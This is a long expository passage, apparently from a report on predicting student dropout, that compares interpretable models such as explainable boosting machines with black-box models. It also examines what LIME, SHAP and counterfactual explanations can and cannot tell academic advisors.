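The software trains the model by building very small decision trees. The first tree may use only one feature, such as the grade average, and improves the predictions only slightly. The next tree uses only the second feature and works on the remaining errors. The software cycles through all the features this way, often for thousands of rounds. Because the steps are small and the features rotate, the model doesn't attribute to the first feature an effect that belongs to another. Finally, the software adds up all the trees for each feature into a single stepped curve, and averages the curves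 from several random samples of students.

The software then looks for pairs of features that together explain some of the remaining errors. For example, failing a course might matter more for part-time students, and a table for that pair of features can capture this. To make a prediction, the computer looks up the student's value on each curve and in each table and adds the results. An advisor could do the same sum by hand, but it would be slow with 30 curves.

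Dsilva, Schleiss and Stober (2023), in *Trustworthy Academic Risk Prediction with Explainable Boosting Machines*, trained EBMs on 31,284 student records from the Open University, a British distance-learning university. The features described students' behaviour in the online course platform, including lateness, the share of assignment deadlines a student has missed. In the week-20 model, a student who has missed fewer than a fifth of the deadlines gets a lateness score of about −1, which multiplies the odds of dropping out by about 0.37 compared with a score of zero.

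The team compared EBMs with four other kinds of model in each week of a 39-week course. Accuracy was similar for all of them except the single decision tree, which did worse. They also measured how early each model got a student right, and combined this with accuracy in one score:

$$HM = \frac{2(1-\text{earliness}) \times \text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{earliness}) + \text{accuracy}}$$

Earliness is the average point in the course at which a model first predicts a student's outcome correctly, so a low value is good and raises the combined score. Stability is the longest run of weeks in which the predictions stay correct, averaged over students. The results for at-risk students were:

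| Model | Early score, dropout | Early score, failure | Stable weeks, dropout | Stable weeks, failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 85.5% | 78.8% | 22.9 | 25.7 |
| Logistic regression | 84.2% | 77.4% | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Decision tree | 85.2% | 82.8% | 22.5 | 20.5 |
| Random forest | 85.6% | 79.3% | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Neural network | 85.9% | 79.0% | 23.0 | 24.3 |

The EBM was within half a percentage point of the random forest and the neural network on both early scores. The decision tree's high score for failure is misleading because it identified failing students early partly by flagging too many others. Its score for students who were not at risk was only 54.6%, compared with 70.0% for the EBM.

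Logistic regression also did nearly as well as the EBM, so the curves and pairs added little here. Shaikhanova, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Predictive Modeling for Educational Equity*, found much the same when they used Open University data to predict failure from the first 14 days of a course. Gradient boosting had an AUC of 0.789 and logistic regression 0.783. The team concluded that choosing an interpretable model lost almost no accuracy in this case, because most of the risk was the sum of separate problems, such as low activity and missed assessments.

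Fitting curves helped more at the Budapest University of Technology and Economics. In *Interpretable Dropout Prediction*, Nagy and Molontay (2023) predicted graduation mainly from school grades, exam results and other information available at enrolment. They trained ten models on 6,398 students who enrolled between 2013 and 2016, and tested them on the 2,110 who enrolled in 2017. CatBoost, another form of gradient-boosted trees, had the highest AUC at 0.774. The EBM reached 0.760, logistic regression 0.734 and XGBoost 0.732.

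The EBM thus closed about two-thirds of the gap between logistic regression and CatBoost, and it beat several black boxes. The remaining gap of 0.014 means that, in every hundred pairs of one graduate and one dropout, CatBoost would order one or two more correctly than the EBM. This gap may be slightly overstated, because the team used the same students to choose CatBoost as the best of ten models and to report its score.

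### Rudin's argument and the replies to it

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that complex models often perform no better than simple ones on tables of meaningful features, such as grades and credits, once analysts have prepared the features well. For data like these, she rejected as a myth the usual assumption that a university has to choose between accuracy and explainability.

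One of her reasons is that analysts who can read a model notice when it does something strange, such as treating an untaken course as a failure. They can then correct the data and refit the model. Over several rounds, this may produce a more accurate system than a black box whose mistakes nobody notices.

Another, more theoretical reason is that most datasets are too noisy to single out one best model, and many different models predict almost equally well. Rudin argued that a large collection of good models is likely to include at least one that people can understand. The Virginia results fit the first part of this argument, since the six models had similar accuracy but ranked students quite differently.

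Rudin's best-known example concerns COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. She and her colleagues found that three if-then rules, based on age, sex and number of previous offences, predicted new arrests in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS did.

Reviews from outside education give her some support. *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) compared machine learning with logistic regression in medical prediction. Machine learning did no better in comparisons at low risk of bias, though it appeared to do better in those at high risk. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed studies that tested neural networks against additive models, the family that includes EBMs,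 on real tabular data. It describes both as state of the art, each with advantages and disadvantages.

Rudin's theoretical argument makes an accurate interpretable model likely but doesn't guarantee one, so a university has to test this on its own records. On the Budapest data, logistic regression had an AUC 0.040 below CatBoost's, which is a meaningful difference. An EBM closed most of that gap, but a university that had tried only logistic regression would have found a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

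Building good features also takes work. Simple models did well in Virginia after researchers had built hundreds of features, but it may be cheaper for a college to let a complex algorithm find patterns in basic data. Rudin accepted that interpretable models can be harder to build, but thought the effort worthwhile when mistakes have serious consequences.

Nagy and Molontay think the trade-off is no longer a problem, because a university can use the most accurate black box and explain its predictions afterwards with tools such as SHAP and LIME. Rudin rejects this because an explanation produced by a second method may not match what the model does. A university can take CatBoost's extra 0.014 and lose little if those explanations are reliable. Otherwise, an EBM looks like the better choice for advising, since an advisor would give up very little accuracy to see the actual calculation.

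The gain matters less to an advisor than to a central office. An additional 681 correct predictions could be useful to a college that can act on them automatically and cheaply. An advisor with a caseload of 300 would get about six more correct predictions and wouldn't know which ones they were.

### Newer black boxes

Automated machine learning (AutoML) has made complex models much easier to build. The software tries many algorithms, adjusts their settings and often combines them into an ensemble, which averages or stacks their predictions. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Nawae, Chankua and Longsaman (2026) used AutoGluon, an AutoML program, on 4,424 student records from a Portuguese polytechnic to predict whether students would graduate, drop out or still be enrolled. The best models had an accuracy of 89.9%.

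The authors say their results confirm a fundamental trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They trained a decision tree to imitate the black box, and its predictions matched the black box's for only about 78% of students. That figure measures only how well one tree can copy a complicated model. To test for a trade-off, they would have needed to train an interpretable model on the students' real outcomes and compare its accuracy with the black box's 89.9%.

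In *Ex-ADA*, Arslan, Gaftandzhieva and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of model directly and found a smaller gap. They predicted which of 642 students at a Bulgarian university would fail a programming course. AdaBoost, which builds a sequence of simple models and gives more weight to the students whom earlier ones got wrong, was right for 82.7% of students. A single decision tree was right for 81.6%, a difference of about seven students. AdaBoost also ranked students better, with an AUC of 0.915 against 0.874. The headline accuracy of 84.1% isn't a fair comparison with the tree, because the team reached it by selecting the most useful features and retraining only AdaBoost.

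Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of black box. The best known is TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of artificial tables and described in *Nature* in January 2025. A university can give it the records of past students along with those of a current student, and it returns a prediction without further training. It outperformed carefully tuned gradient-boosted trees on benchmark tables with up to 10,000 rows.

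Many student datasets are about that size, so models like TabPFN could well improve on the results above. They are even harder to follow than a random forest, because each prediction depends on the whole table of past students and on patterns learned from artificial data. A university can't learn from general benchmarks how much accuracy such a model would gain over an EBM on its own records.

### Why published scores can be too high

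A model's score in a research paper predicts its performance in an advising office only if the test resembles real use. The most serious problem is data leakage, which occurs when a model is trained or tested on information it wouldn't have when making a real prediction. Paz (2025), in *A Leakage-Aware Data Layer for Student Analytics*, gives the example of the total number of terms a student was enrolled. In a complete record, this number nearly reveals whether the student dropped out, since dropouts stop enrolling, but it isn't yet known for a current student.

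In the Open University data, 60% of dropouts leave in the first ten weeks. Dsilva and colleagues trained a separate model for each week but don't mention removing students who had already left. Keeping those students in the data would be a subtle form of leakage, because the week-20 model would be credited with "predicting" that someone who left in week 5 would drop out. Students who have left keep missing deadlines, which might help explain why lateness was the most important feature.

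AdVizor's 89.8% accuracy seems to come from testing the model on students' actual grades, but advisors use the tool before the semester starts, when those grades don't exist. The software therefore simulates possible grades around a predicted average and feeds them to the model. Any error in the simulated grades adds to the model's own errors, so its accuracy in an advising meeting is probably lower.

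Some features are legitimate but become available too late to be much use. Arslan and colleagues describe a German early-warning system whose accuracy was 79–85% after one semester and 95% after four, but by then many of the students who most needed help will have left. Their own model relies heavily on attendance and the second midterm exam. The midterms also count toward the course grade, so the model is partly predicting that grade from one of its components.

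The most influential feature in the Portuguese study was the number of courses a student had passed in the second semester, so a model that uses it can't warn anyone during the first. Shaikhanova's day-14 model has a much lower AUC, but an instructor could act on it early in the course. When it flagged 15% of students, 84% of the flags were correct, and it caught 35% of the students who went on to fail. In a group of 1,000 students, it would flag 126 correctly and 24 wrongly, and miss about 234 who go on to fail.

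Studies also commonly divide past students at random into a training group and a test group. Students who started in the same year share teachers, exams and economic conditions, so a model can learn patterns specific to that year and appear to do well on the test. Nagy and Molontay avoided this by testing on a later cohort, which matches how a university would use a model.

Later students can differ a good deal from earlier ones. In the Virginia study of platform data, the average age of new students was 22 in the training terms and 27 in the test term, which took place during the pandemic. The share of Hispanic students fell from 13.1% to 5.9%. A random split would have hidden these changes by mixing earlier and later students.

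Artificial records can create a similar problem. Nawae's team had far fewer students in the "enrolled" group than in the "graduate" group, so they used SMOTE, which creates new records by blending those of similar students. This is commonly done to training data, but their account suggests that they added 2,203 artificial records before making the random split. If so, about a third of the test records would have been artificial, and some of those would have been blends of students in the training group, which makes them easier to classify.

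Arslan and colleagues cite another team's ensemble that reached only 77.4% on what appears to be the same Portuguese dataset. The 12.5-point difference can't all be attributed to artificial records, since the teams used different models and methods. Still, 89.9% is too optimistic for a university to use in planning.

These problems probably favour black boxes. A random forest or boosted ensemble is flexible enough to fit individual training records closely and so predict well for near-copies of them, whereas a logistic regression with a few features isn't. The results here are consistent with this explanation. In the two comparisons that tested on later students, black boxes beat logistic regression by 0.006 and 0.040 in AUC, while AdVizor's much larger lead in accuracy came from cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the same pool of records. Because the measures differ and there are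 only three studies, this pattern is a reason for caution rather than a firm conclusion.

Paz suggests testing a model on both a random split and a later cohort. If the score is much lower on the later cohort, the data may contain a leak.

### CAPIRE and its student archetypes

Paz designed a system called CAPIRE to prevent leakage. The university first chooses a cutoff, the latest point at which it has all the data it needs and can still help a student. The software then calculates every feature from records before that point and uses later records only to determine what happened to the student.

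Paz tried this on 1,343 civil engineering students at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, 57% of whom eventually dropped out. The cutoff was a year and a half after enrolment. The dropouts left after 2.8 years on average, which would leave about 1.3 years to help them, but the cutoff is too late for those who leave in the first year.

Some of the 44 features show how careful design can make complex information readable. One measures how much trouble a course causes:

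$$\text{friction} = \frac{\text{students who dropped the course}}{\text{students who attempted it}} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{students who failed it}}{\text{students who attempted it}}$$

If 30 of 100 students drop a course and 20 fail it, its friction is 0.30 + 0.10, or 0.40. Averaging this over a student's courses shows whether the combination was unusually hard. An advisor can understand and check that average, even if the model that uses it is complicated.

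CAPIRE gives an advisor an archetype, meaning a group of past students with similar records, instead of a risk score. An algorithm found 13 archetypes of at least 40 students each. In one, students had dropped every course they started, and over 80% eventually left the programme. Students in another had few academic problems, but about 59% still left, perhaps because of money, health or family. In the most successful group, 21% left. These descriptions could help an advisor choose between tutoring and counselling, which a risk score alone can't do.

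The archetypes cover only 847 of the 1,343 students, or 63%. The algorithm did not place 356 others in any group, and the rest were in groups too small to use. An advising tool based on these archetypes would need another way to assess the more than one-third of students they leave out.

In CAPIRE, a random forest assigned students to the right archetype 94.9% of the time, but this is not its accuracy at predicting dropout. Another algorithm had already formed the archetypes from the same features, so the forest was mostly relearning that grouping. It also only had to classify students who fitted an archetype. Paz presents the result as evidence that accuracy doesn't require a black box, but the study doesn't compare the system's dropout predictions with those of any other model, and the random forest is itself a black box by the definition used here.

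Paz also argues that logistic regression is underpowered unless it includes interactions between features, such as age combined with repeated failures. His evidence comes from assigning archetypes, where interactions were important, but that is a different task from predicting dropout. In Shaikhanova's comparison, a model without interactions lost almost no accuracy. If interactions do matter, an EBM can include the most useful pairs.

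Eight academic advisors and three department heads gave feedback on the archetypes. They recognised the groups from experience and connected them with informal labels such as "chronic repeaters". According to Paz, staff tended to give too much weight to what students were like when they arrived and too little to how their studies had developed since. He also reports that advisors had found earlier pilots with opaque models hard to interpret or act on, but gives no details of them.

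Advisors' recognition of an archetype is fairly weak evidence, because a plausible story about struggling students will remind most advisors of a student they know. The paper's text describes the members of one archetype as the youngest group, with no jobs when they enrolled, but a summary table describes them as adult entrants who often work. An advisor might recommend a bridging course to the first kind of student and a lighter timetable to the second.

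## What can an explanation of a black-box prediction tell an advisor?

An advisor who receives a black-box risk score without reasons can decide to phone the student but has little information to guide the conversation. A post-hoc explanation is meant to supply the reasons. After developers have trained the model, a second method runs altered records through it, measures how the score changes and reports which features mattered for this student. Rudin objected that such a report may not match what the model does. How closely it matches depends on the method, and most research on student models uses LIME, SHAP or counterfactual explanations.

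### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) stands in for the black box with a simple formula that holds only near one student. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work with any model, because it uses only the model's inputs and outputs. For a student with a grade average of 2.5 and one failed course, it works as follows:

1. The software makes several thousand altered copies of the student's record. One copy has an average of 2.7, another has no failed course, and so on.
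2. It runs every copy through the black box and records the risk scores.
3. It gives each copy a weight, close to 1 if the copy resembles the real student and close to 0 if it doesn't.
4. It fits a small linear model to the copies and their scores, using only a handful of features.

The advisor sees the weights of that small model, usually as bars that push the risk up or down. In symbols, the software looks for

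$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the student, $z$ an altered copy, $f$ the black box and $g$ a candidate for the small model. $D$ measures how far a copy is from the student, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance, and $\Omega$ penalises a small model that has too many features. For a random forest of 1,000 trees, Ribeiro and colleagues ran this calculation with 5,000 copies in under three seconds on a laptop.

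Choosing $\sigma$ is awkward because it means deciding how close a copy must be to count as near. Suppose that, with everything else fixed, a tree-based model gives this student a 20% risk at any grade average of 2.3 or more and 45% below that. If LIME uses only copies with averages between 2.4 and 2.6, every copy scores 20% and the grade average gets a weight of zero. If it uses copies spread evenly between 2.0 and 3.0 and weights them equally, the fitted line falls by about 3 percentage points for every tenth of a grade point. An advisor who saw the second explanation might wrongly tell the student that slightly better grades would lower the score, when the model gives the same 20% at 2.5 and at 3.0.

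Ribeiro and colleagues themselves warned that if the black box is highly nonlinear even among students similar to the one in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation. The software can, however, estimate how well the small model fits and show the user. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also notes the need to know how closely the small model mimics the black box. Without a measure of fit, an advisor can't tell whether a LIME chart is based on a good approximation or a bad one.

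The altered copies are also random, so two runs for the same student can produce different bars. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation has several sources of uncertainty. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP steadier than LIME in a test on artificial data.

### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) assigns each feature a share of the gap between a student's score and the average score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed the method from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players.

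A hypothetical model uses two features, whether the student failed mathematics (A) and whether the student works 20 hours a week (B). If a feature is unknown, the software averages the model's predictions over other students' values for that feature.

| Features known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| A only | 30% |
| B only | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

The credit for each feature depends on which one the software adds first. If it starts with A, A adds 10 percentage points (20% to 30%) and B then adds 20 (30% to 50%). If it starts with B, B adds 5 points (20% to 25%) and A then adds 25 (25% to 50%). SHAP averages over the two orders, so A receives (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points and B receives (5 + 20) / 2 = 12.5. These add up to the 30-point difference between 20% and 50%.

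With more features, the same averaging over orders gives

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the full set of features, $S$ is any subset without feature $i$, and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Thirty features have more than a billion subsets, so most software estimates the sum from a sample or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

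In the example, A alone adds 10 points and B alone adds 5, so without an interaction the two together would give 35%. The other 15 points arise only because the student has both problems. SHAP splits them equally between the two features, so the chart shows bars of 17.5 and 12.5 points but doesn't show the interaction. A second model with no interaction could predict 37.5% with A only, 32.5% with B only and 50% with both, and its SHAP values would be the same.

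An advisor would want to know which model made the prediction. With the first, the advisor would naturally ask whether the job leaves the student any time to catch up on mathematics, while with the second, the job and the failed course are separate issues. Some SHAP software can calculate interactions separately, and an explainable boosting machine shows its selected pairwise interactions in separate tables, but the usual bar chart doesn't show which model was used.

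The 17.5 is also not the amount by which the risk would fall if the student had passed mathematics. If the software treated A as unknown again, the prediction would fall by 25 points, from 50% to 25%. That 25% is an average over students who passed and students who failed, so a pass would give a different figure.

The bars also depend on the comparison group. For a linear formula with unrelated features, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the student's value and the average:

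$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - E[x_i])$$

The earlier logistic regression gave the grade average a weight of −1.2. If the software compares a student who has a 2.5 with students who average 3.0, the student's grades contribute −1.2 × (2.5 − 3.0) = +0.6, and the chart shows them raising the risk. If it compares the same student with others in a hard engineering programme, where the average is 2.3, the contribution is −0.24 and the chart shows grades lowering the risk. Both charts are correct, but an advisor needs to know which students the software used for comparison to interpret either one.

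Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values meet three conditions at once. The contributions must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must contribute zero, and if a model changes so that a feature matters more, that feature's contribution must not shrink. This is an advantage over LIME, whose usual settings can break the first or the third condition. But none of the conditions requires the chart to show interactions between features, or a feature with a large bar to affect the student's life.

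When the software fills in unknown features, it commonly takes the shortcut of treating features as independent, so it may test the model on a student with a 3.9 average and four failed courses. Tiukhova, Vemuri and colleagues (2024) defend this shortcut in *Explainable Learning Analytics* because it accurately reflects the model, even if it departs from the data. That's reasonable for someone auditing the model, but the explanation is less useful to an advisor because it rests partly on how the model treats students who don't exist.

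### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the student's record that would have changed the prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions, to help people understand a decision, contest it or alter a future one. The software searches for a nearby record $x'$ that gets the desired outcome $y'$:

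$$x'=\arg\min_{x'}\ L\big(f(x'),\,y'\big)+d(x,x')$$

$L$ is a penalty for missing the desired outcome, and $d$ is the distance from the student's real record.

The earlier logistic regression can illustrate this too. It gave a 33% risk to a part-time student with a 2.5 average and one failed course. If the office flags everyone above 25%, any one of these changes would remove the flag:

| Change to the record | New risk |
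|---|---|
| Grade average of 2.84 instead of 2.5 | 24.8% |
| Full-time instead of part-time | 23% |
| No failed course | 18% |

All three are correct statements about the formula. Which one the student hears depends on $d$, and somebody has to decide whether $d$ treats a third of a grade point as a bigger change than a switch to full-time study. The second statement could also be bad advice. If part-time students leave more often because many of them have jobs, a student who keeps the job and takes more courses may become more likely to leave, even as the risk score goes down.

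Researchers want a counterfactual to change the prediction by altering few features, each only slightly, and to describe a student who could plausibly exist. Cavus and Kuzilek (2024), in *An effect analysis of the balancing techniques on the counterfactual explanations*, report that over 120 methods are known. They tested three, one of them in two versions, on random forests that used weekly click counts to predict who would fail a science and technology course at the Open University.

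They were mainly interested in the effect of balancing the training data, as the team at Marist had done. WhatIf, a method that looks for similar real students with the desired outcome, produced 2,910 counterfactuals without balancing, 4,050 when the team dropped some passing students and 2,370 when it duplicated failing ones. Much of the difference comes from how many students each model predicted would fail. All of WhatIf's totals are multiples of ten, so it probably gave ten counterfactuals per student, which would mean that predicted failures ranged from 237 to 405. A technical choice that advisors never hear about can therefore decide whether a student needs a counterfactual at all.

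The study provides less evidence about the quality of the counterfactuals. In the results, the two versions of a method called NICE score best, but in the conclusion Cavus and Kuzilek praise a different method, MOC, for realistic counterfactuals that change few features. They also don't follow any individual student from one model to another, so their paper doesn't show how often the suggested change would differ between models. And because the features were clicks per week, a counterfactual might consist of more clicks in week 6, which a student in week 20 can't go back and add.

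### Different methods give different reasons

The three methods measure different things, so their results can differ. Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) tested how much they differ on student data in *Evaluating the Explainers*. They trained neural networks to predict who would pass each of five open online courses run by EPFL, a Swiss university, using 42 weekly measures of behaviour, such as videos watched and time spent on problems. They used LIME, two versions of SHAP and two methods based on counterfactuals, DiCE and CEM, to explain the predictions for 100 students per course, half of whom had passed. The sample was small because computing a counterfactual took about 30 minutes per student.

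The team compared the methods by converting every explanation into a list of importance scores. The two versions of SHAP nearly matched, as expected, and DiCE was fairly close to them, but LIME differed most from the rest. In the course the team examined most closely, LIME gave high scores to a few features, all from the second half of the course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. An advisor with the LIME chart would have talked to students about the last few weeks, while one with the CEM chart might have discussed the start of the course.

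The five methods' top-five lists partly overlapped. They contained 13 different features in total, compared with 5 if the lists had been identical and 25 if they had shared none. But when the team plotted all the explanations together, they clustered by method rather than by course, so the choice of method affected the reasons given more than the student's course did.

Nobody knows which method was right, because nobody can read the network to check. The team tested the methods indirectly in one course, where the material in week 5 built on week 4 and week 9 built on weeks 5 and 6. LIME, SHAP and CEM all partly detected the first link. They differed on the second, which LIME missed. Even this test is inconclusive, since the network may have predicted the week-9 grades without using weeks 5 and 6.

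These were online learners with no advisor, and part of the disagreement may come from converting counterfactuals into importance scores. Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), reprints the study, so it isn't a replication. The closest thing to a replication is *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction* (2026), in which Lu, Rajendra and colleagues used the scores of 244 students on 42 pieces of work in a campus computer science course at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. They trained a neural network on three semesters and tested it on 67 students from a fourth. After 24 pieces of work, it identified 19 of the 24 students who finished below a C and wrongly flagged one other student.

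SHAP and DiCE gave increasingly different rankings as the semester went on. With all 42 scores in, almost no piece of work held the same position in both rankings. Rank correlation is a fairer measure, because exact matches become harder as a list grows, and two random orderings of 42 items would match in only about one place. The correlation fell to about 0.2, which means that the two methods put roughly 60% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance.

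Across the whole class, though, both methods ranked homeworks 1 to 4 and 6 among the most influential coursework. Lu and colleagues suggest that instructors start with the factors both methods identify for a given student. If there is no overlap, the instructor chooses between the factors that SHAP indicates lowered the prediction and the changes that DiCE indicates would reverse it. This rule is sensible as long as the instructor remembers that both methods describe the same network. If the network has learned a chance pattern, both methods may well pick it out, and Lu and colleagues say that agreement between the methods isn't evidence of a cause.

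### New students, new reasons

When universities retrain their models, the explanations for the predictions can change. Tiukhova and colleagues studied two first-year courses at a Belgian university over three academic years, 2018–19 to 2020–21, with about 660 to 720 students per course each year. They trained eight kinds of model on 16 measures of online activity and used SHAP to list the eight most important features for the whole class.

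An old model applied to the next year's students kept 84–100% of its top eight features. A model retrained on the new students agreed much less with the old one. The lowest overlap was 54%, for XGBoost in the accountancy course going into the pandemic. Two lists of eight drawn at random from 16 features would overlap by 50% on average, so very little of that model's ranking survived. Naive Bayes, the most stable model, kept 89% in the same comparison.

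The pandemic explains some of this, since it changed how students studied. But in the other course, global economics, retraining did not significantly change most models' accuracy, and the overlap in the first year-to-year comparison still ranged from 59% to 84%. A model can keep predicting about as well while the reasons shown to the advisor change. This fits Rudin's point that many different models predict almost equally well, and it should worry an office that bases its advice to students on last year's chart.

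One feature, total time in the course platform, stayed in the top eight for all eight models, in both courses and across every change of year. The team sees stable features like this as a basis for study advice. But a stable predictor can still be a poor target for that advice. Students who work hard spend longer online, but a student can also add time without learning more by leaving the page open during dinner.

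### Explaining the model and explaining the student

Lea Cohausz's *When Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) bases its argument on the difference between why a model produced a prediction, which LIME and SHAP explain, and why a student is struggling, which an advisor wants to know. The advisor has to learn the latter from the student's actual circumstances, perhaps with the model's help.

Her example is Bob, a student who a model predicts will drop a course while he takes three others. Two of them teach related material, so they help him with the course but also add to his workload. The third only adds workload. LIME or SHAP would probably show all three as harmful, and a counterfactual search might find that dropping one of the related courses reverses the prediction. The best advice is to drop the unrelated course, but neither kind of explanation would point an advisor to this, because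 neither includes the concepts of workload and competence.

Cohausz proposes a three-step method. First, LIME or SHAP identifies the features that matter most to the prediction. Second, software changes those features one at a time, then in pairs and larger groups, until it finds the smallest change that reverses the prediction. Third, people group students with similar explanations, read the social science on each feature, and draw a diagram of what causes what, including factors the university hasn't measured. They then turn the diagram into a regression and check whether the estimated effects fit the diagram.

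Cohausz first tested this on 10,000 artificial students with 26 yes-or-no features whose effects she had set herself. A neural network predicted the dropouts with 99.5% accuracy, so any mistakes in the explanations were unlikely to come from a bad model. Eight of the features had no effect, but SHAP listed seven of them for at least one student, and LIME listed one. She therefore prefers LIME. The stability tests would suggest the opposite, but they measure how consistent explanations are, not whether they pick the right features.

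LIME and SHAP both failed on interactions between features. Two features each lowered the risk on their own but raised it sharply in combination with a third. For students who had all three, both methods tended to show each feature as raising the risk. An advisor following these explanations would have told those students to give up two things that were individually good for them.

The regression in the third step recovered most of the true effects, but Cohausz wrote it knowing how she had made the data, and she put back two features that LIME had missed. So the test shows that the regression works if the theory behind it is right, but not how often researchers will get the theory right. One useless feature also passed all three steps. It happened to be more common among dropouts, LIME selected it, changing it reversed a prediction, and it was significant in the regression.

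The real data came from a first-year course in theoretical computer science at the University of Mannheim, with 1,738 registrations between 2010 and 2020. The best model was 87% accurate. Cohausz explained the 26 test cases in which it predicted dropout, and a single change was enough to reverse the prediction in 14 of them. For the third step, she drew the diagram from the features of the largest group, which had only 12 cases, and ran the regression on the training data.

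The clearest result was that students who planned to take the exam about two months after the lectures dropped out more than those who planned to take it right after them. Cohausz reasons that the later group neglect the course during the semester or forget the material afterwards, and she would encourage students to choose the earlier date. But students who are already behind have good reason to choose the later one. If that explains the pattern, pushing them into the early exam would not help them and might harm them. The regression results would look much the same under either explanation, and only a trial or much more data could distinguish the two. Cohausz acknowledges that she hasn't tried the method with real students.

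Her pipeline is better than reading advice directly from a bar chart, mainly because it requires someone to write down the causal assumptions so that others can challenge them. It takes so much work that a university could use it for a few large courses, but hardly for every flagged student. Interpretable models need it too, because a weight in a logistic regression can mislead about causes as easily as a SHAP bar.

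### What an advisor can say to a student

Each method supports a fairly narrow statement.

| Method | An advisor could say | It doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "For records close to yours, the model gives a higher risk when there are more missed deadlines." | "Every deadline you meet will cut your risk by 3 points." |
| SHAP | "Your score is higher than average, and the failed mathematics course accounts for the largest part of the difference." | "If you had passed mathematics, your risk would be 17.5 points lower." |
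| Counterfactual | "The model wouldn't have flagged someone with your record and a 2.84 average." | "Get your average up to 2.84 and you'll be fine." |
| Causal analysis | "We think the long gap before the later exam makes it harder, so consider the earlier one." | "The later exam is why you're at risk." |

Most students will mistake statements in the left-hand column for those in the right-hand column unless the advisor explains the difference. The advisor may also confuse the two, particularly when the chart makes no sense. In *Explaining Explainability*, a study of programming students, the researchers found some SHAP explanations incomprehensible and went back to the students' work patterns to interpret those explanations.

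Some features a model uses are beyond the student's control. Cohausz found that age was among the most frequent reasons for predictions at Mannheim, and in eight cases changing it reversed the prediction. She says advisors should not tell students that their age may be holding them back, and doing so seems unlikely to help. But the university can use the information. If older students are struggling because of childcare or the timetable, it can change the timetable.

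Hiding such features from the advisor as well is riskier. Suppose a student's score is 30 points above average and age accounts for 12 of them. If the software leaves age off the SHAP chart, the remaining bars add up to only 18 points, and the advisor may assume that the student's behaviour accounts for the rest. It would be better to show the 12 points under a heading such as "background, not something to advise on". Counterfactual software can limit its search to things the student can change, but for some students it will find no realistic change. It should report that instead of proposing an unrealistic target, such as a 3.9 average by Christmas.

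A student may also ask whether age or nationality affected the score. The advisor should answer truthfully. If the score has led to an automated decision with serious effects, European law may require an explanation.

A student can't undo a past failure but can talk about it. If a failed mathematics course has the longest bar on the chart explaining the prediction, the advisor can ask the student what happened. The advisor will learn more about what to do next from the answer, whether it is illness, night shifts or weak algebra, than from the length of the bar.

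## Do advisors trust a model they cannot see into?

Few researchers have asked advisors this question directly, and their studies are small. The most detailed is an experiment with LADA, a dashboard that estimates a student's chance of passing the courses on a semester plan. Gutiérrez and colleagues, who first published *LADA* online in 2018, watched experienced and inexperienced people use it at two universities. In interviews, American advisors gave other reasons for distrust, many of which would apply equally to a model that anyone could read.

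### How LADA makes and rates a prediction

LADA's percentage is the pass rate of similar past students. The software measures similarity by average grade and course load. It groups past students using fuzzy C-means, a clustering method that allows a student to belong partly to several clusters, and uses the cluster nearest to the current student.

For a student on a common path, the software can search for past students who took the same five courses. Few past students will match an unusual plan that closely, so for those plans it may compare only the mix of subjects, such as two mathematics courses and one in design, or just the number of courses.

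The advisor sees the result as one of five colours, each covering 20 percentage points, from turquoise for a chance of 80–100% ("very easy") through green, yellow and orange to red for under 20% ("very hard"). A lighter plan will usually get a better colour, because the student has to pass every course on it. If a student had an independent 80% chance of passing each course, the chance of passing all five would be $0.8^5$, or 33% (orange). With three courses, it would be 51% (yellow).

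A second light rates the prediction itself, from "very poor" to "excellent", in the same five colours. It uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened:

$$BS=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(f_t-o_t)^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the predicted chance of success in case $t$, $o_t$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $N$ is the number of cases. A perfect score is 0. If the model gives each of ten students an 80% chance of success and eight of them succeed, the score is (8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8²) / 10, or 0.16.

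This model is much simpler than a random forest, and an advisor could follow it if the screen showed the similar students and how they had done. LADA's screen showed how many past students had taken and passed each course, and how many records the prediction used, but not the cluster behind the percentage. The designers' choice of what to display was therefore the main reason the advisors couldn't see into the model.

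### Twenty-six participants and three students

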